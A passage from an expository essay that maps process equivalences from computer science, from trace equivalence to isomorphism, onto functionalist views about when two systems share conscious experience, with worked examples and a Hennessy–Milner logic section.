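# Process equivalences from traces to isomorphism as a scale of functionalist views about consciousness

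## Functionalism and the question of when two systems are organized alike

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's role in a system makes it the kind of state it is, whatever the system is made of. *Functionalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the deliberately crude example of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be out of the state, and wincing or moaning. Some pattern of neural activity may play that role in humans, and something else may play it in a very different creature, which would then also be in pain. Functionalists about consciousness hold that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences.

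Functionalists have no agreed definition of "the same functional organization". Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, rightly complain that functionalists appeal to organization "in an unspecified sense". Computer scientists have faced a similar question about when two processes behave alike, and have answered it with a scale of exact definitions. At the loose end, two processes are equivalent if they can perform the same sequences of actions. At the strict end, their diagrams of states and transitions must match one to one. A functionalist who means something definite by "organized alike" should be able to say which of these definitions, if any, comes closest to that meaning.

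### Behaviour, role and grain

Behaviourism is older than functionalism and sits below it on any such scale. Behaviourists tie the mind to behaviour alone, but "behaviour" can mean either actual behaviour or dispositions. Actual behaviour is what a system does. A disposition is what it would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A man holding still for a photograph and a waxwork of him behave alike for a minute, but their dispositions have almost nothing in common. The serious behaviourists worked with dispositions. For them, "Henry has a toothache" meant roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw.

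Critics replied that no mental state carries a disposition by itself. Someone may believe that it is going to rain and still leave their umbrella at home because they enjoy getting wet. What a belief leads to depends on the person's other mental states, so functionalists include those states in the definition. In Hilary Putnam's early version, a mind is a machine with a table of instructions. If the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ. Believing that it will rain is then a disposition to take an umbrella if one looks at the forecast and is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block concludes that a behaviourist must grant minds to some possible systems to which a functionalist need not, since only the functionalist sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

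Such a table can be coarse or fine. The grain of a description is how much detail of the system's organization it keeps. A table for a brain might have one row for every arrangement of firing neurons, or only a few rows for states such as "awake" and "drowsy", and both tables could be true of the same brain. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, notes that the computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at once, along with their various sub-computations. He concludes that there is no privileged mapping from a physical object to "the" computation it performs. The same problem arises for talk of "the" functional organization of a brain.

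### Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance

An invariance principle is a claim that systems alike in some stated respect are also alike in conscious experience. The best-known one is David Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization "at a fine enough grain" has qualitatively identical ones.

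Chalmers defines a functional organization by a number of abstract components, a number of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency relations. These relations specify how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on earlier component states. The definition doesn't specify what the components are, so a silicon system could in principle have the organization that a brain has at the level of neurons. Two systems are "functional isomorphs" if they share a functional organization and are in corresponding states at the time in question. Without the second condition, Chalmers remarks, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization while certainly not sharing his experiences.

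The principle is limited in two ways. Chalmers means it as a law of nature in the actual world, and he allows that an unconscious duplicate is at least intelligible. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, adds that it is a conditional, so it would remain true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to realize the organization that consciousness needs.

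Chalmers describes a system's organization at a level fine enough to determine its behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the neural level is probably fine enough for the brain, and that a coarser one might be. This sets a minimum level of detail, but many descriptions of the same brain meet it. Two systems could match under one of those descriptions and differ under another, and Chalmers does not settle which description then determines whether they are organized alike. The definition also allows an organization with a single component that has an enormous number of states, though Chalmers does not point this out. Such a description can fix every behavioural disposition as well as a description of eighty-odd billion neurons can. Chalmers plainly has the neurons in mind, and in his work on computation he prefers "combinatorial-state automata", whose states have separate parts,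 because they capture organization to a finer grain. But his condition about dispositions does not by itself require this finer grain.

### Functionalism alone does not fix the grain

A more careful statement of functionalism might close the gap. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes three positions that are often all called functionalism.

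Bare functionalism holds only that causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states wholly determine what mental states a system has. Computational functionalism makes the riskier claim that the right computational structure alone suffices for consciousness. The two views differ over whether concrete effects matter. A simulated oven cannot cook a turkey, and a bare functionalist can insist that a mind like ours needs real inputs and outputs, just as a poison must tend to make someone sick. For a computational functionalist, any inputs and outputs will do if they stand in the right abstract relations. Digital computational functionalists add that the computation must be digital, which excludes analogue computation and any other non-digital kind the brain may perform.

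The three positions differ over which kinds of causal relation count, but none settles how closely the internal relations of two systems must agree. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this. No two materials respond identically to every disturbance, so functionalists need some limit on which differences matter, and they "tend not to commit to specifics". He suggests that a single giant lookup table is probably too different from us inside, while a system that segments the visual world into objects, stores long-term memories, monitors its own goals and so on is "probably close enough". This guess is sensible but falls well short of a criterion. Opponents also leave the question open. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), an attack on computational functionalism, describes its target as the hypothesis that experience emerges from "abstract causal topology", which leaves open when two topologies are the same.

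Functionalists disagree about how much a system's internal organization matters. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a mainstream view on which the detailed neuron-level wiring matters, so a system could have all of a person's input-output properties and no mind. He favors an "input-output functionalism", on which the wiring between the sensory and motor surfaces of the brain is irrelevant. Organicism, the view that only a biological organism can have a mind like a human one, is at the far end of his spectrum. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends a related view, on which consciousness is a matter of metabolism, and two systems may share their whole causal organization and still differ in physical constitution. If that is right, even the strictest match of organization is not enough for consciousness, and the choice among equivalences has no bearing on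 it.

### A drinks machine as a transition system

Computer scientists use the labelled transition system to make such matches exact. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a set of triples (s, a, t), each meaning that the system can go from state s to state t by action a. Each triple can be drawn as an arrow from s to t labelled a. A machine that sells hot tea can be described this way.

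| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | insert coin | Paid |
| Paid | refund | Ready |
| Paid | press button | Heating |
| Heating | boil | Served |
| Served | take cup | Ready |

The table has four states and five arrows. No arrow for "press button" leaves Ready, so the machine does nothing if a customer presses the button before paying.

This machine is deterministic because its current state and the action together fix its next state. If the coin slot wears out, some coins may drop straight through into the tray. Two arrows marked "insert coin" then leave Ready, one to Paid and one back to Ready, so the machine is no longer deterministic. The cause may be chance or something the description omits. If light coins always fall through and heavy ones never do, a finer description with "insert light coin" and "insert heavy coin" as separate actions is deterministic. So whether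 a system counts as deterministic can depend on how finely we describe it.

Kanai and Ma define a system as deterministic, with a function that assigns exactly one next state to each pair of state and input. Putnam and most other machine-state functionalists preferred to model the mind as a probabilistic automaton, whose table gives only the probability of each next state. Several equivalences that differ in general coincide for deterministic systems, so the choice of model can determine whether functionalists who favor different equivalences disagree about which systems are organized alike.

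Then there is the matter of who is looking. A customer sees coins, buttons and cups. A technician with a meter also sees the water boil. Suppose a second machine keeps its water hot all day and goes directly from Paid to Served when someone presses the button. Leaving the delay aside, no customer could ever tell the two machines apart, and the technician could do it with one cup of tea. The interface is the set of actions, inputs, outputs and readings that count as observable when somebody compares two systems. Until someone fixes it, the question whether the two machines are equivalent has no answer. (For the customer, boiling is a silent step, an internal transition that the interface does not show.)

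Kanai and Ma make the same point with a lift. Two internal configurations of a lift controller are one functional state if no future interaction "within the relevant interface" could distinguish them, even if their registers or relays differ. They add that a theory's substantive commitments enter through the choice of interface, because different inputs, interventions or time scales may yield different structures. This choice is harmless for tea and lifts, but it is most of the dispute about brains. If the interface includes only the nerves that enter and leave the brain, everything in between is hidden. If it also includes an electrode reading from every neuron, the internal wiring becomes part of the observable behaviour. Schwitzgebel's bare and computational functionalists also disagree about the interface, or at least about its labels. The bare functionalist may require "boil" to name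 real boiling, while the computational functionalist accepts any event in the right place in the diagram.

A claim that two systems have the same organization therefore means little unless it specifies how broad the interface is and how strictly the systems must match within it.

### What computer scientists wanted equivalences for

Process equivalences set how strictly two systems must match. Their inventors wanted to check whether programs do what people expect of them, and had no interest in experience. An engineer writes a specification as a simple transition system and the program as a complicated one, then has to show that the two behave alike. Or she has a faster component and must know whether it can replace the old one without disrupting the larger system. *Injective Objects and Fibered Codensity Liftings* (2021) describes "which states behave the same?" as a fundamental question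 once somebody has modelled a program mathematically.

The question of when two systems are organized alike has many answers. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, arranged eleven of them in one framework, and the fuller version, *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, has fifteen. He motivates them by imagining an observer who pushes buttons on a machine and watches what happens. An observer with better equipment can tell more machines apart.

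Engineers choose among these relations by what they need to preserve. A standard concern is deadlock, where a process can make no further move. Two processes can have the same possible sequences of actions even though only one of them can deadlock, so comparing sequences is too loose for anyone who cares about deadlock. In *Branching Time and Abstraction*, van Glabbeek gives a reason to prefer stricter relations. A protocol verified against observers with one set of tools may fail the comparison when the observers become slightly more powerful, whereas a proof that respects the full branching structure of the processes holds for all of these observers. The usual objection to such strict relations is that they separate processes that no realistic observer could tell apart.

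Very little of this reasoning carries over to consciousness unchanged. The engineer knows which property she wants to keep and can check whether the network hangs, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether two systems have the same experience. It is also unclear why an outside observer's equipment should matter, since the question is what the system itself experiences.

The preference for strictness carries over, but a stricter principle covers fewer pairs of systems. If P ~ Q means that P and Q are equivalent under some chosen relation, the matching invariance principle is that whenever P ~ Q, P and Q have the same experience. A stricter relation holds only when ~ holds, so its principle follows from the original, and moving to it can never make a true principle false. In the limit, the principle covers only exact physical duplicates. Few would dispute that version, but it has no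 implications for silicon systems. Two systems that fail to match under a strict relation may also still have the same experience, because the principle makes equivalence sufficient for sameness of experience, not necessary. A functionalist would like to know how loose the relation can become before the principle is false.

### The literature that joins the two fields

Few authors have framed the question in these terms. In *Computational versus Causal Complexity*, Scheutz (2001) argued for using bisimulation, a step-by-step matching of states, to define when a physical system implements a computation, and he left the consequences for functionalism open. About 25 years later, Kanai and Ma's *Canonical Functionalism* proposed identifying a system's functional organization with the smallest machine that has the same complete input-output behaviour. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism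 and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) then judged this proposal incomplete because it equates a lookup table with any system whose outward behaviour the table reproduces, so they added internal interventions and readings to the comparison.

Some related work addresses the question indirectly. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) formally describes a single circuit in two ways, by its whole states and by combinations of its parts. It concludes that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's intrinsic cause-effect power, is already false under the first description and unfalsifiable under the second. *Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) models unconscious processes as coalgebras, a general mathematical form that covers labelled transition systems, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive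 processing* (2025) draws on bisimulation, a concept from the same branch of mathematics. In an online discussion, *Defining causal isomorphism*, one participant asks what would have to hold between two programs for consciousness in one to imply consciousness in the other. The participant finds point-by-point isomorphism too strict and a match under any invertible function too loose.

The main work connecting a particular equivalence with functionalism is by Scheutz and by Kanai and Ma. No one seems to have argued in print that any of the relations between the loosest and the strictest is the right standard for sameness of experience. One such relation is failures equivalence, which compares what two systems may refuse to do as well as their traces. Arguments for or against using these relations as standards therefore have to come from their definitions.

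## The process equivalences, from traces to isomorphism

Before anyone can compare two transition systems, each needs a starting point. Mironov (2010), in *Theory of Processes*, draws a chocolate machine as three states in a ring, with a double circle around the state in which it waits for a coin. Below, a process is a transition system with one such starting state, and a state is reachable if some sequence of arrows leads to it from there. Any state can itself serve as a start, so the letters p and q can stand for states or for whole processes. The definitions need a few symbols:

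- p –a→ q means that p can perform action a and become q.
- p –σ→ q means that p can become q by performing the actions of a finite sequence σ in order. The empty sequence is ε.
- I(p) is the set of actions that p can perform next. Van Glabbeek calls it the menu of p.
- a.p performs a and continues as p. The process p + q has a choice between the first steps of p and those of q, and continues as whichever one it took. A process that has nothing left to do stops, so a.b performs a, then b, then stops.

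Van Glabbeek leaves open whether the actions are assignments to variables or falling dominoes, so they can also be stimuli and replies. He also leaves open what determines which of two arrows with the same label a system follows. In most of the examples below, a can stand for hearing a question, b for answering yes and c for answering no.

### Traces and completed traces

A trace is a sequence of actions that a process can perform from its start:

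Traces(p) = { σ : p –σ→ q for some q }

Two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. Here are two trace-equivalent processes, with every state written out.

```
a.(b+c)      p0 –a→ p1     p1 –b→ p2     p1 –c→ p3

a.b + a.c    q0 –a→ q1     q1 –b→ q3
             q0 –a→ q2     q2 –c→ q4
```

The processes a.(b+c) and a.b + a.c both have the traces ε, a, ab and ac. If a is hearing a question and b and c are the possible answers, someone who fits a.(b+c) can still give either answer after hearing the question, whereas someone who fits a.b + a.c can then give only one, though the label a doesn't show which.

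Traces record what a process can do, which is less informative than what it would do. In the two processes below, a is an injury and b is a groan.

```
a.b          k0 –a→ k1     k1 –b→ k2

a.b + a      m0 –a→ m1     m1 –b→ m2
             m0 –a→ m3
```

No arrow leaves m3. Both processes have the traces ε, a and ab, but a creature that fits a.b will groan after the injury if nothing prevents it, while one that fits a.b + a may stay silent. Van Glabbeek explains the difference with a warranty. The seller of a.b can guarantee that b will eventually happen, provided that a ends, but the seller of a.b + a cannot. The behaviourists who defined a toothache as a disposition to moan presumably wanted this guarantee, so trace equivalence is too loose for them when a system is nondeterministic.

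Completed traces repair this particular fault. A completed trace is one that can end in a state with an empty menu:

CompletedTraces(p) = { σ : p –σ→ q for some q with I(q) = ∅ }

Completed trace equivalence requires two processes to have the same traces and the same completed traces. The only completed trace of a.b is ab, whereas a.b + a has both a and ab.

### Failures and readiness

Completed traces do not separate a.(b+c) from a.b + a.c, because both can end only after ab or ac. The difference appears when the surroundings restrict what can happen. Suppose the person has to answer on a form that is missing the "no" box. Someone in state p1 can still tick "yes", but someone in state q2 has nothing to tick and leaves the form blank.

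Failures make this difference part of the comparison. A failure is a pair of a trace and a set of actions, all of which the process may be unable to perform after that trace:

Failures(p) = { (σ, X) : p –σ→ q for some q with I(q) ∩ X = ∅ }

After a, the process a.b + a.c may be in q1, where it refuses {c}, or in q2, where it refuses {b}, but it can never refuse {b, c}. The process a.(b+c) can refuse neither b nor c after a. So (a, {b}) is a failure of a.b + a.c but not of a.(b+c), and the two processes are not failures equivalent.

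Two processes with the same failures also have the same traces and completed traces. A sequence σ is a trace exactly when (σ, ∅) is a failure, since any state can refuse the empty set. It is a completed trace exactly when (σ, A) is a failure, where A is the set of all actions.

Failures equivalence has a blind spot of its own, which appears if we add a third branch to a.b + a.c.

```
a.b + a.c + a.(b+c)    r0 –a→ r1     r1 –b→ r4
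                       r0 –a→ r2     r2 –c→ r5
                       r0 –a→ r3     r3 –b→ r6     r3 –c→ r7
```

Both answers are open in state r3, so it can refuse only sets that contain neither b nor c. State r1 can refuse all of those sets too. Adding r3 therefore adds no failures, and a.b + a.c has the same failures as a.b + a.c + a.(b+c). But only the larger process has a state in which a person has heard the question and is still undecided.

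Readiness equivalence catches the difference because it compares exact menus:

Ready(p) = { (σ, X) : p –σ→ q for some q with I(q) = X }

Only the larger process has the pair (a, {b, c}). Readiness also determines failures, since (σ, X) is a failure exactly when some ready pair (σ, Y) has a menu Y that shares no action with X.

It would be odd for a functionalist to disregard r3, because being undecided looks like a different state of mind from having settled on an answer. r3 is not failures equivalent to any state that a.b + a.c can reach. The starting states have the same set of failures only because that set combines the failures of all the states that the same trace can lead to. To avoid combining them, a definition has to match individual states with each other.

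### Simulation and ready simulation

A relation R between states is a simulation if, whenever p R q and p –a→ p′, there is a q′ such that q –a→ q′ and p′ R q′. If a simulation relates p to q, q can simulate p. Two processes are simulation equivalent if each can simulate the other.

The process a.(b+c) can simulate a.b + a.c. If q0 is matched with p0, both q1 and q2 with p1, q3 with p2, and q4 with p3, every arrow on the q side has a matching arrow on the p side. But a.b + a.c cannot simulate a.(b+c), because p1 would have to be matched with a state that can perform both b and c, and neither q1 nor q2 can.

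A simulation requires one process to match every move the other can make, but not the other's inability to make a move. For example, a.b and a.b + a are simulation equivalent even though the second may stop after the injury without a groan. It then stops in state m3, which has no moves, so k1 matches it trivially.

A ready simulation is a simulation R in which related states have the same menu, so p R q implies I(p) = I(q). The match between m3 and k1 fails this requirement. Two processes are ready simulation equivalent if there is a ready simulation in each direction. Bloom, Istrail and Meyer introduced this relation, and Larsen and Skou independently introduced it as 2/3-bisimulation.

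The two directions may use different relations, which leaves a gap. De Frutos Escrig and Gregorio Rodríguez illustrate this gap in *Process Equivalences as Global Bisimulations* with the following pair, where the letters no longer stand for questions and answers.

```
a.(b.c + b.d)            u0 –a→ u1     u1 –b→ u2     u2 –c→ u4

u1 –b→ u3     u3 –d→ u5

a.(b.c + b.d) + a.b.c    v0 –a→ v1     v1 –b→ v2     v2 –c→ v4

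v1 –b→ v3     v3 –d→ v5
                         v0 –a→ v6     v6 –b→ v7     v7 –c→ v8
```

The left-to-right relation pairs each u-state with the v-state of the same number. The right-to-left relation pairs v1 to v5 with the u-states of the same number, and v6, v7 and v8 with u1, u2 and u4. Paired states have the same menus, so the processes are ready simulation equivalent. However, u1 can still reach d and its partner v6 cannot. The definition allows this difference because the right-to-left relation only requires u1 to match the steps of v6, not the reverse.

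### Bisimulation

Bisimulation closes the gap by demanding a single relation that works both ways. A relation R is a bisimulation if, whenever p R q:

- for every step p –a→ p′ there is a step q –a→ q′ with p′ R q′; and
- for every step q –a→ q′ there is a step p –a→ p′ with p′ R q′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and two processes are bisimilar if their starting states are. David Park gave this formulation of an idea that goes back to Robin Milner, who used it to define equality between communicating programs.

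De Frutos Escrig and Gregorio Rodríguez also describe bisimulation as a game. An attacker picks either of the two diagrams and makes a move in it. The defender must then make a move with the same label in the other diagram. The processes are bisimilar if and only if the defender can always answer, however the attacker plays. The game is hard for the defender because the attacker may switch diagrams between moves.

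In the last example the attacker wins in three moves. She goes from v0 to v6 by a, and the defender has to go from u0 to u1. She then switches diagrams and goes from u1 to u3 by b, which the defender can answer only by going from v6 to v7. Finally, she performs d from u3. No arrow labelled d leaves v7, so the defender loses.

One process can be bisimilar to another that has more states.

```
a.b           k0 –a→ k1     k1 –b→ k2

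a.b + a.b     d0 –a→ d1     d1 –b→ d3
              d0 –a→ d2     d2 –b→ d4
```

The processes are bisimilar because we can relate k0 to d0, k1 to both d1 and d2, and k2 to both d3 and d4, and every arrow on either side then has a matching arrow on the other. Bisimulation ignores the second copy of a.b as long as it leads to nothing new, whether it is a backup circuit or an accident of manufacture. A bisimulation can relate a single state to any number of others, so a system with three states can be bisimilar to one with three million.

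### Trees and isomorphism

Anyone who thinks the second copy matters needs a stricter relation. The unfolding of a process is a new process whose states are the paths through the old one from its start state. The new start state is the empty path. An arrow labelled a goes from one path to another if the second extends the first by one step labelled a. The unfolding is always a tree, because each path is a separate state and arrows lead only to longer paths. Two processes are tree equivalent if their unfoldings are isomorphic, in the sense defined below.

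The processes a.b and a.b + a.b are bisimilar, but they are not tree equivalent because the first unfolds into a line of three states and the second into a fork of five. Van Glabbeek warns that a transition system in the usual sense can conceal this difference, because it records that p can become q by a, but not in how many ways. If both copies of a led to the same state, there would be only one arrow from the start, and a.b + a.b would have the same tree as a.b. The trees differ here only because the two copies lead to separate states, d1 and d2.

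Unlike the original diagrams, trees do not show whether a process ever returns to an earlier state.

```
one-state loop    s –a→ s

two-state loop    t0 –a→ t1     t1 –a→ t0
```

Both unfold into the same endless line of a-steps. They are not isomorphic, however. An isomorphism is a one-to-one function f from the reachable states of one process onto the reachable states of the other that takes start to start and satisfies

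s –a→ t if and only if f(s) –a→ f(t)

No such function exists between one state and two. If the action is a tick, the two-state loop tracks whether the number of ticks so far is odd or even, but this never affects what it does. Van Glabbeek proves that an isomorphism is the same as a bisimulation that pairs each state with exactly one state in the other diagram. He adds that process theorists almost never have a reason to tell isomorphic diagrams apart.

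A functionalist might have reason to distinguish isomorphic systems, because a state in a transition system has no parts. For example, a dial that steps through four positions is isomorphic to a pair of binary switches that steps through 00, 01, 10 and 11, since the diagram of each is a loop of four states. The two devices may still differ in functional organization as Chalmers defines it, because his definition depends on the number of components, and the dial has one while the pair of switches has two. So although isomorphism is the strictest relation on this scale, a functionalist could require a stricter one.

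### Hennessy–Milner logic

For most pairs that are not equivalent, a single statement can express what sets them apart. Matthew Hennessy and Milner designed a small logic for such statements. Its formulas have four forms:

- ⊤ is true of every process.
- φ ∧ ψ is true of p if both φ and ψ are.
- ¬φ is true of p if φ is not.
- ⟨a⟩φ is true of p if p –a→ q for some q of which φ is true.

The formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨c⟩⊤) is true of a process that can perform a and arrive in a state where both b and c are possible. It is true of a.(b+c), because of p1, and false of a.b + a.c. It also distinguishes a.b + a.c from a.b + a.c + a.(b+c), which have the same failures. In the example of the person and the question, the formula holds exactly if hearing the question can leave the person undecided.

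The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩⟨d⟩⊤ uses negation to distinguish the two processes that ready simulation could not separate. It is true of a process that can perform a and reach a state where it cannot perform b followed by d. The larger process satisfies it because it can perform a and reach v6. The smaller one doesn't, because its only a-step leads to u1, where it can perform b and then d.

Hennessy and Milner proved that two processes are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas, provided that each trace leads to only finitely many states. Van Glabbeek credits Hollenberg with showing that only one of the two processes needs to meet this condition. The theorem fails without it. Suppose one process begins with a choice among chains of one a, two a's, three a's and so on, and another has all of these chains and also an endless one. Each formula describes only a fixed number of steps, and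 some finite chain matches the endless one for that many steps. The processes therefore satisfy the same formulas, but they are not bisimilar, because a defender who answers the endless chain with a finite one eventually runs out of moves. A description with finitely many states always meets the condition, so the theorem holds for most purposes in the philosophy of mind.

The logic also provides a common way to compare equivalences that were originally defined in quite different ways. Each looser equivalence corresponds to a restricted set of formulas, and two processes are equivalent if they satisfy the same formulas in that set.

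| Equivalence | Formulas on which the processes must agree |
|---|---|
| Traces | only ⊤ and ⟨a⟩, as in ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩⊤ |
| Completed traces | as for traces, but the formula may end with "no further action is possible" |
| Failures | as for traces, but the formula may end with a set of actions that are impossible |
| Readiness | as for traces, but the formula may end with an exact menu |
| Simulation | ⟨a⟩ and ∧ anywhere, no ¬ |
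| Ready simulation | as for simulation, with exact menus allowed anywhere |
| Bisimulation | all formulas, with infinite conjunctions where the branching is infinite |

De Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues (2013), in *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics*, choose the largest suitable set of formulas for each relation. Then one relation is stricter than another exactly when its set contains the other's. The table cannot include tree equivalence or isomorphism because bisimilar processes satisfy the same formulas, so no formula of this logic can separate a.b from a.b + a.b. Van Glabbeek knows of no other modal logic that fits tree equivalence.

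For finite processes, a computer can carry out the whole comparison. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (2021) extends the bisimulation game so that the attacker's winning strategies yield formulas that separate two processes, and the simplest of these show the loosest relations under which the processes differ. *Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (2023) treats the equivalences as a hierarchy of sets of such formulas. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace* (2024) extends the method to processes with silent steps, measuring formulas along eight dimensions. Given the diagrams of two minds, a computer could therefore determine which of these equivalences held between them, though we would still face the philosophical difficulty of knowing which one matters.

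### Van Glabbeek's classification is a partial order

One relation is at least as strict as another if any two processes that are equivalent under the first are also equivalent under the second. The following diagram shows this ordering for the relations defined above, with stricter ones higher up.

```
                 isomorphism
                      |
               tree equivalence
                      |
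                bisimulation
                      |
              ready simulation
               /            \
              |          readiness
              |              |
         simulation       failures
              |              |
              |       completed traces
               \            /
                   traces
```

It is a simplified version of the linear time–branching time spectrum that van Glabbeek published in 1990 and extended in 2001. "Linear time" refers to relations near the bottom, which compare single runs, and "branching time" to those near the top, which also compare the points at which the runs divide. Van Glabbeek proved each of the inclusions in the spectrum and gave counterexamples to show that no others hold. (Isomorphism is not among his fifteen relations, but he treats it in the same text.)

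The diagram has two arms because simulation and failures equivalence are not comparable. The processes a.b and a.b + a are simulation equivalent, but their failures differ because only a.b + a can refuse b after a. Conversely, a.b + a.c has the same failures as a.b + a.c + a.(b+c) but cannot simulate it. Recording more detail than failures still does not guarantee simulation equivalence. Van Glabbeek compares a.b.c + a.b.d with a.(b.c + b.d), which match even when the exact set of available actions is recorded at every step of every run. They are not simulation equivalent, because only a.(b.c + b.d) can, after a, still do either b then c or b then d.

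The full spectrum contains a similar split between readiness and failure trace equivalence, which compares refusals in the middle of a run as well as at the end. Readiness separates a.b + a.c from a.b + a.c + a.(b+c), but failure trace equivalence does not. The processes a.(b + c.d) + a.(f + c.e) and a.(b + c.e) + a.(f + c.d) differ only in that d and e are swapped, and they have the same ready pairs. But only the first can perform a, refuse b, and then perform c and e. Readiness misses this difference because it does not connect what a process refused in the middle of a run with what it did later.

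So the relations form a scale only in a loose sense. One functionalist might think simulation equivalence is enough for sameness of experience, and another might think failures equivalence is enough. Neither principle implies the other, and a counterexample to one may not be a counterexample to the other. Both principles would follow if trace equivalence were enough, and either one implies that ready simulation equivalence is enough. Someone who could not choose between them might require both simulation and failures equivalence. Van Glabbeek notes that the possible relations form a complete lattice, so for any collection of them there is a least strict relation that is at least as strict as every member.

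The partial order also does not cover every respect in which two systems can differ. In 1990 van Glabbeek listed four dimensions and at least three more that he set aside. Besides branching, they include silent actions, infinite behaviour, probabilities, real time, the inner workings of single actions, and the causal dependence between actions. His processes perform one action at a time, unlike brains. The omission of causal dependence should worry functionalists most, because they define mental states by their causal relations. Let a and b be the firing of two neurons. If the neurons fire independently, either may go first, and the diagram is that of a.b + b.a. A mechanism that first picks an order and then fires the neurons in that order can have the same diagram. So even a strict match of diagrams does not guarantee the same causal relations. Putnam's probabilistic automata also fall outside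 the spectrum, because the arrows in its diagrams carry no probabilities.

Process theorists accept having so many relations. Van Glabbeek writes that the right choice depends on the application, and that finding the "true" relation is not the task of process theory. In a passage that de Frutos Escrig and colleagues quote, Tony Hoare says that he and Milner started from opposite ends. Milner's theory treated processes as equal only where this seemed absolutely essential, so that others could add more equalities later. Hoare's treated as many processes as equal as it could while keeping the most essential distinctions. A functionalist can also start from either end. But a claim about which systems have the same experience is either true or false, and convenience for an application cannot settle it.

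### A proposed correspondence with views about the mind

Philosophers of mind have rarely used these definitions, so most of the correspondences in the table below are proposals. They follow from what each definition counts and what matters on each view. Two have some support in print, one in Scheutz's use of bisimulation and the other in Kanai and Ma's input-output criterion. Kanai and Ma prove that their newer, richer comparison reduces to this criterion when the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only reading is the external output. With inputs and outputs as labels, the criterion amounts to trace equivalence. But their systems are deterministic, and for deterministic systems all the relations from traces to tree equivalence coincide, so the criterion does not select one of those rows over another.

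*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes analytic behaviourism, the view that whatever acts conscious is conscious, as a "shallow functionalism" on which mental states depend only on input-output behaviour. It contrasts this with Putnam's functionalism about the deeper functions. The label fits the behaviourist rows at the top of the table, but the paper does not say which process equivalence the shallow view needs. The groaning example suggests that a behaviourist who means dispositions needs at least completed trace equivalence, and the example of the form with a missing box suggests that failures equivalence would suit her better.

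The bisimulation row needs a qualification, because functionalists usually define a state by its causes as well as its effects. For example, they define pain partly by its tendency to be caused by injury. Whether two states are bisimilar depends only on what can happen from them onwards. Comparing whole processes from their starting states takes some of the causes into account. If the two processes are bisimilar, any sequence of actions that leads to a state in one can also lead to a bisimilar state in the other.

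Behaviourism about actual behaviour has no row because it is coarser than every equivalence listed. It depends only on the one sequence of actions a system happens to perform, whereas even trace equivalence depends on every sequence the system could have performed. The waxwork and the man it copies therefore match in actual behaviour but not in their traces. Strictly, a comparison of actual behaviour is between histories rather than systems, since two identical machines behave differently if only one of them ever receives a coin.

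| Equivalence | Differences that do not count | View for which it would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | when choices fall; whether the system may stop early | a behaviourism about abilities alone; for deterministic systems, input-output functionalism |
| Completed traces | when choices fall; what the system refuses while it could still do something else | a behaviourism about dispositions, if nothing outside restricts the system |
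| Failures | extra states that add no new refusals, such as being undecided | a behaviourism about dispositions in any surroundings |
| Readiness | which earlier menus go with which later behaviour | a behaviourism that also counts the exact options open at the end of a run |
| Simulation | inability and early stopping | no established view; perhaps a functionalism about the positive abilities of inner states |
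| Ready simulation | differences that appear only if one state must match another in both directions | no established view; a functionalism about inner states that stops short of a single two-way match |
| Bisimulation | duplicate states and duplicate branches | role functionalism, if a state's role consists in what it can lead to |
| Tree equivalence | whether the system returns to an earlier state or enters a new one just like it | no established view; it would have to count duplicate branches but not repeated states |
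| Isomorphism | what the states are made of; whether they have parts | machine functionalism that takes the table of states literally; Chalmers's principle requires matching components as well |

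## The view that complete input-output behaviour is enough

Functionalists at the loose end of the scale think that if we knew how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, we would know everything about its organization that matters to its experience. The most exact version of this view is canonical functionalism, which Kanai and Ma put forward in May 2026. They were answering the charge that a physical system computes something only relative to an observer who decides what its states stand for. Their construction needs no such decisions because it groups a system's states by what the system would go on to do from them. Once a theorist has fixed the interface, the system's own transitions determine the grouping.

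### States as possible futures

Kanai and Ma model a system as a Moore machine, a deterministic transition system in which every state displays an output. It has a set X of states, a starting state x₀, a function δ that gives the next state δ(x, i) for each state x and input i, and a function o that gives the output o(x) of each state. An input history is a finite sequence of inputs. If δ*(x, w) is the state that the machine reaches from x after the history w, then the complete future behaviour of x is the function

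b(x, w) = o(δ*(x, w))

This function covers every input history the machine could receive from x onwards, including those it never will. Two states x and y are equivalent if b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every w, so no future input could distinguish them.

The canonical functional structure of a system S, written Can(S), merges equivalent states. Its states are the equivalence classes of the reachable states of S, and it takes its outputs and transitions from S. These are well defined because equivalent states have the same output (let w be the empty history ε) and any input takes equivalent states to equivalent states. If some history w distinguished δ(x, i) from δ(y, i), then i followed by w would distinguish x from y.

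Kanai and Ma's example is a machine that outputs whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. It starts in state a.

| State | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
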